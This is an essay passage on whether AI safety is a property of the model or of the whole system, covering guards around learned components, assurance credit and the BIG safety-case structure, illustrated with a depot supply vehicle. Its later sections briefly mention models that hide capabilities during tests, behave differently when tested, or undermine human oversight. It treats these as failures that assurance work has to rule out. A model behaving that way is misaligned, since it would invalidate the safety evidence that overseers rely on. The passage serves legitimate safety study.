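*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) calls the collection of such contracts for one AI system its trustworthiness profile. A contract can cover just the algorithm ("the detector finds 9,999 of every 10,000 people in the depot's images") or the whole system ("the vehicle stops before it hits anyone"). Supporters of the system view think that only contracts about the whole system can establish safety.

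### The argument for the system view

The argument has three premises: harm depends on use and surroundings, mishaps can occur even when every part works as specified, and a strong claim about a guarded system can rest on only weak assumptions about its learned part.

According to Habli, a learned component interacts with other software, hardware, the physical environment and people. It also operates in a social and political setting, such as one where managers rely on technology to make up for a staff shortage. For the supply vehicle, giving one supervisor ten vehicles instead of four would change the risk even if the detector stayed the same.

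The same reasoning applies to deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compare building a model that nobody can misuse with building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They argue that the mistaken assumption that safety resides in the model has led to practices such as heavy spending on adversarial testing before release and the search for a threshold of computing power above which a model becomes dangerous. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a language model asked to rewrite a passage may be helping a foreign student improve an essay or helping a cheat disguise a copied one. The text can be identical in both cases, so the model cannot tell from the text which it is doing.

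Harm always depends on the setting in which a model is used, but what the model can do still affects how likely harm is. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that explains how to make a dangerous pathogen injures nobody until a person with the will and the materials acts on the explanation. Still, a developer who removes the model's ability to give that explanation makes many harmful uses less likely at once.

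Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known advocate of the second premise. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety emerges from the way parts interact, and that nobody can judge the safety of a valve without knowing which plant it is in. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook a signal from the unfolding landing legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and software worked as their designers had specified, but the designers had not required the software to ignore that signal.

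Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers often draw the system's boundary too tightly, around the machine and its immediate users. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a machine-learning system that monitors prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases the analysis found previously unrecognised social and organisational hazards, which someone testing only the algorithms would have had no reason to look for.

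The third premise makes the system view useful as well as true, because it gives designers something to build. Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace. As a guard, a conventional navigation system measures the drone's position, and a conventional autopilot takes over near the edge. To show that the drone stays inside, engineers need only two assumptions about the network, that it cannot disable the guard and that it cannot push the drone over the edge faster than the guard reacts. They can establish both from the wiring and the drone's top speed, without knowing whether the network flies well. This does not cover a collision with another aircraft inside the block, which would need a different guard.

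Some guards don't need to perceive anything. When a language model translates written requirements into a formal specification, a conventional tool can check the result and return any errors for the model to fix, repeating until the specification passes. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a design passes such a check, it does not matter how the model produced it. The method fails where no reliable tool exists, and it can also fail when a design is too original for the tool, as an asymmetric aeroplane might be for a simulator that assumes symmetry.

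In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a participant who modernises business software said "I don't trust AI at all" and placed trustworthiness in human validation, risk assessment and quality gates outside the model. Others listed qualities such as robustness and repeatability, which a tester could look for in the model itself. The interviews show how people in industry use the word, but failure counts from systems built on each view would be stronger evidence.

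### One detector in two vehicles

The supply vehicle allows a direct test of the system view. Two vehicles in the same depot carry identical detectors, each of which misses 1 person in 10,000. The vehicle without a guard has 0.4 expected mishaps in ten years, while the one with a range sensor has about 0.02, after allowing for causes that disable both sensors. Because the detectors are identical, they cannot explain this twentyfold difference. If a third copy of the detector were used to count visitors at the base's open day, a miss would make the count wrong but injure nobody.

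The test can also keep the vehicle the same and change the detector. If the base keeps the range sensor but has a detector that misses 1 person in 1,000, and 5 per cent of its misses still share a cause with guard failure, expected mishaps rise from about 0.02 to about 0.2. The detector therefore matters a great deal even in a guarded vehicle. The comparison shows that a detector cannot be called safe without naming the vehicle, the depot and the guard. The original detector can still be said to miss 1 person in 10,000 under given conditions, because that is true in both vehicles.

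### Objections and replies

Critics can attack the third premise by asking how the guard detects its surroundings. If it has to recognise people, it probably contains machine learning, and the base has moved its problem from one network to another. The same difficulty arises outside vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that may discriminate by race even though its developers removed race from the data, because it uses a substitute such as the postcode. A guard that checked the system's decisions for bias might itself need machine learning to infer each applicant's race.

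This limit is serious because a learned guard raises the earlier doubts about failure rates and shared failures again. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and call for research on assuring perception. Proofs of robustness would not be enough, since a stable answer can still be wrong. The remaining advantage of the system view is that designers can give the guard an easier task. A guard that only has to detect a solid object needs far less evidence than a detector that has to predict where a cyclist will go.

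Another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many safety measures belong to the system or its setting, but argues that others make most sense at the level of the model, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Some measurements of a model are useful in many systems. For example, if a developer shows that a detector tolerates blurred images, every buyer with a vibrating vehicle can use the result.

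The measurement may not hold in other conditions, as an experiment that Habli and colleagues describe shows. Researchers compared six image classifiers on a standard set of small photographs. The best two scored 85.17 and 84.07 per cent on the original images. The researchers then added increasing amounts of haze, blur or contrast change, and a different classifier took the lead as the haze thickened. A buyer who chose by the original scores could pick the wrong model for a foggy depot. Robustness was a real property of each model that anyone could measure again, but deciding which model was better required knowing the weather in which it would be used.

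General-purpose models pose a different problem, because their developers release them before anyone knows which systems will contain them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the assessment of a system in its setting downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns the properties of a general-purpose model apart from any particular use, such as whether it can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. If safety claims always required a known setting, the developer of such a model could make none, and thousands of buyers would each have to find the same flaw. Habli adds that buyers often lack the access to the model and its data needed to estimate the likelihood of harm.

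Arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a flaw appears in 1 request in a million, and 1,000 organisations each send the model 10,000 requests a year. Each organisation can expect to see the flaw once a century, while the developer's customers together can expect to see it ten times a year, so only the developer is well placed to find it. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that a general-purpose tool meets more demands than any single application and so perhaps needs stronger assurance, though it is harder to assure.

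Habli and colleagues propose a compromise for behaviours that are worrying in almost any setting, such as hiding a capability during tests or undermining human oversight. They recommend that developers show with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, without calling it safe or unsafe, and that someone assess the safety risk as soon as the setting is known. This seems right, partly because a model that behaves differently under test would invalidate the evidence for every system built on it. But it is hard to be confident that a model lacks such a behaviour, as the review of DeepMind's safety case showed.

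The last objection is commercial and legal. A base buying a detector has to compare suppliers before the vehicle is finished. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) calls for standardised results that let buyers rank systems by their trustworthiness, from independent evaluators who examine deployed systems and not just models. These two demands conflict, because the same detector will give different results in two depots. Car buyers compare fuel consumption on a standard test cycle, knowing that their own will differ. A standard set of depot scenes could let buyers compare detectors in the same way, provided that the base recalculated the miss rate for its own fog and crouching loaders.

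A comment on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an essay on an online forum for AI alignment research, explains that a metal rod is equally strong whether or not a standard for such rods exists, but that building it into a car without one would be unwise because nobody would have good grounds for relying on it. Similarly, a certificate for the detector would leave the vehicle's risk unchanged but give the base a reason to believe one of the numbers in its calculation.

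A claim about the whole system can also hide who is responsible for a part. After a collision in fog, the detector's supplier may say that it never promised performance in fog, the sensor's maker may produce a perfect test record, and the base may say that it bought an approved vehicle. The remedy is to write a separate claim for each part, with its conditions and the name of whoever has to support it. Neither supplier can certify the proportion of detector misses that share a cause with guard failure, because it depends on both parts. The vehicle's expected number of mishaps is 0.0004 or 0.02 depending on that proportion, so the contract should assign the claim about it to the company that assembles the vehicle.

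### Two perspectives and assurance credit

Bloomfield and Rushby say the disagreement is about assurance credit, which is how far a safety argument relies on a given component behaving well. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers give learned components little or no credit and surround them with guards. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to earn credit for the learned component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination.

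They write from the dependability side because strong assurance requires a kind of understanding that they consider infeasible for learned components. By "strong" they mean failure rates of around one in a billion, by "modest" about one in a million, and by "weak" one in a thousand. There is a precedent in how engineers handle commercial software and "software of uncertain pedigree" in critical equipment. Engineers could not inspect how others wrote these programs, so they arranged the equipment so that safety did not depend on the software.

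The guarded supply vehicle shows what different amounts of credit are worth. The range sensor fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and expected mishaps have to stay below 0.001 in ten years to keep the hazard out of the High band. Apart from the first row, the figures assume that the two sensors fail independently:

| Miss rate the argument assumes for the detector | Clean encounters needed to support it | Expected mishaps in ten years | Guard failure rate needed to leave the High band |
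|---|---|---|---|
| It misses everyone (no credit) | 0 | 4 | below 1 in 4 million |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.04 | below 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.004 | below 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.0004 | below 1 in 400 |

With no credit for the detector, the base doesn't need to test it or assume that the two sensors fail independently, because they cannot fail together more often than the range sensor fails alone. But the base can then claim only that the vehicle will have at most 4 expected mishaps, ten times the figure for the vehicle without any guard. The actual risk is far lower, but the base has not used most of what it knows. Each tenfold increase in credit relaxes the requirement on the guard tenfold, but the base then has to test the detector and show how often the range sensor fails in the cases that the detector misses.

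A design that gives learned components no credit therefore suits systems like the drone in its block of airspace, where conventional equipment can do the entire safety task. For most other systems, Bloomfield and Rushby expect designs to fall on a spectrum between the two perspectives. Guards that use some machine learning might be nested inside successively simpler ones, with a conventional guard outermost. Bloomfield and Rushby tell readers who would grant learned components some confidence to read "unassured" in their diagrams as "somewhat assured". A safety argument by Dong and colleagues falls in the middle of the spectrum. It meets many of Bloomfield and Rushby's requirements, but much of its evidence comes from statistical estimates of how reliable the learned components are. Bloomfield and Rushby call this reasonable from the trustworthiness perspective, but they would themselves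 want checks while the system runs.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main complaint about the trustworthiness side is that its evidence is out of proportion to the risks it describes. Some developers speak of existential risk, which should require stronger evidence than aircraft software does, but then rely on teams of testers who look for bad behaviour. For the most critical aircraft software, assurance typically costs more than development. The complaint is fair, but the dependability side also has difficulty with general-purpose models. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for such a model can enforce only very general rules and would have to understand the situation to apply them, so it could provide only weak assurance. For a chatbot that answers open questions, most of the available evidence may be about the model itself.

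### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues have proposed a four-part argument, called BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded), that brings both kinds of claim into one safety case. The top level is an ethical argument that the benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on the people affected. One or more system arguments support it, each claiming that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life, both inside and outside its intended conditions. Model arguments support the system arguments, with one type for models built for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models. Developers can link the two types when they adapt a general-purpose model to a narrow task.

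For the supply vehicle, together with the language model that lists closed lanes, the claims might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Loaders do not carry the risk while others get the benefit | Risk to each group; consultation with the loaders |
| System | Fewer than 0.001 expected mishaps in ten years | Hazard analysis, fault tree, joint tests of both sensors |
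| Specific-purpose model | The detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000 in depot conditions | Tests for each situation, records of the training data |
| General-purpose model | The language model does not behave differently under test | The supplier's evaluations and outside audits |

The detector could meet its claim while the system claim failed, because shared causes leave the vehicle with about 0.02 expected mishaps. The base would then know to look for ways to stop mud from disabling both sensors, since a better detector is not the obvious remedy. The ethical claim could also fail on its own if the crouching loaders bore most of the remaining risk.

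The links also run from a hazard down to a requirement on the model. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that detects wildfires with a neural network. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the requirements include recognising 95 per cent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest and locating a fire to within 200 metres. Another hazard is that crews rush to a fire that does not exist, so the system must not raise more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. An engineer can trace an accuracy requirement on the network back to the harm that motivated it.

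Their most detailed example is a learned system that recommended doses of a drug to raise blood pressure in intensive care patients with sepsis. Sudden large changes in dose can injure a patient. The system recommended such changes in 35 per cent of 2,160 cases, while doctors had made them in 3 per cent. The researchers added the change in dose to the model's inputs and retrained it with a penalty for large changes. The share of cases with such recommendations fell to 8 per cent. The researchers used the clinical hazard to identify which property of the model to change, and they changed it inside the model, so the example partly supports each side of the debate. It does not establish that patients would do better, because the researchers evaluated the recommendations on records of past cases and measured the same quantity that they had penalised in training.

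The BIG argument is still mostly a structure. Habli and colleagues illustrate its parts with different systems, without working through any one system from the ethical claim down to the data, and they ask for case studies. They say safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have not yet been independently scrutinised. They acknowledge that industries have adopted safety cases because the method looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review criticised the way a safety case can become a paper exercise. The supply vehicle's engineers could likewise link every claim to the next and still be wrong about the 5 per cent of shared failures.
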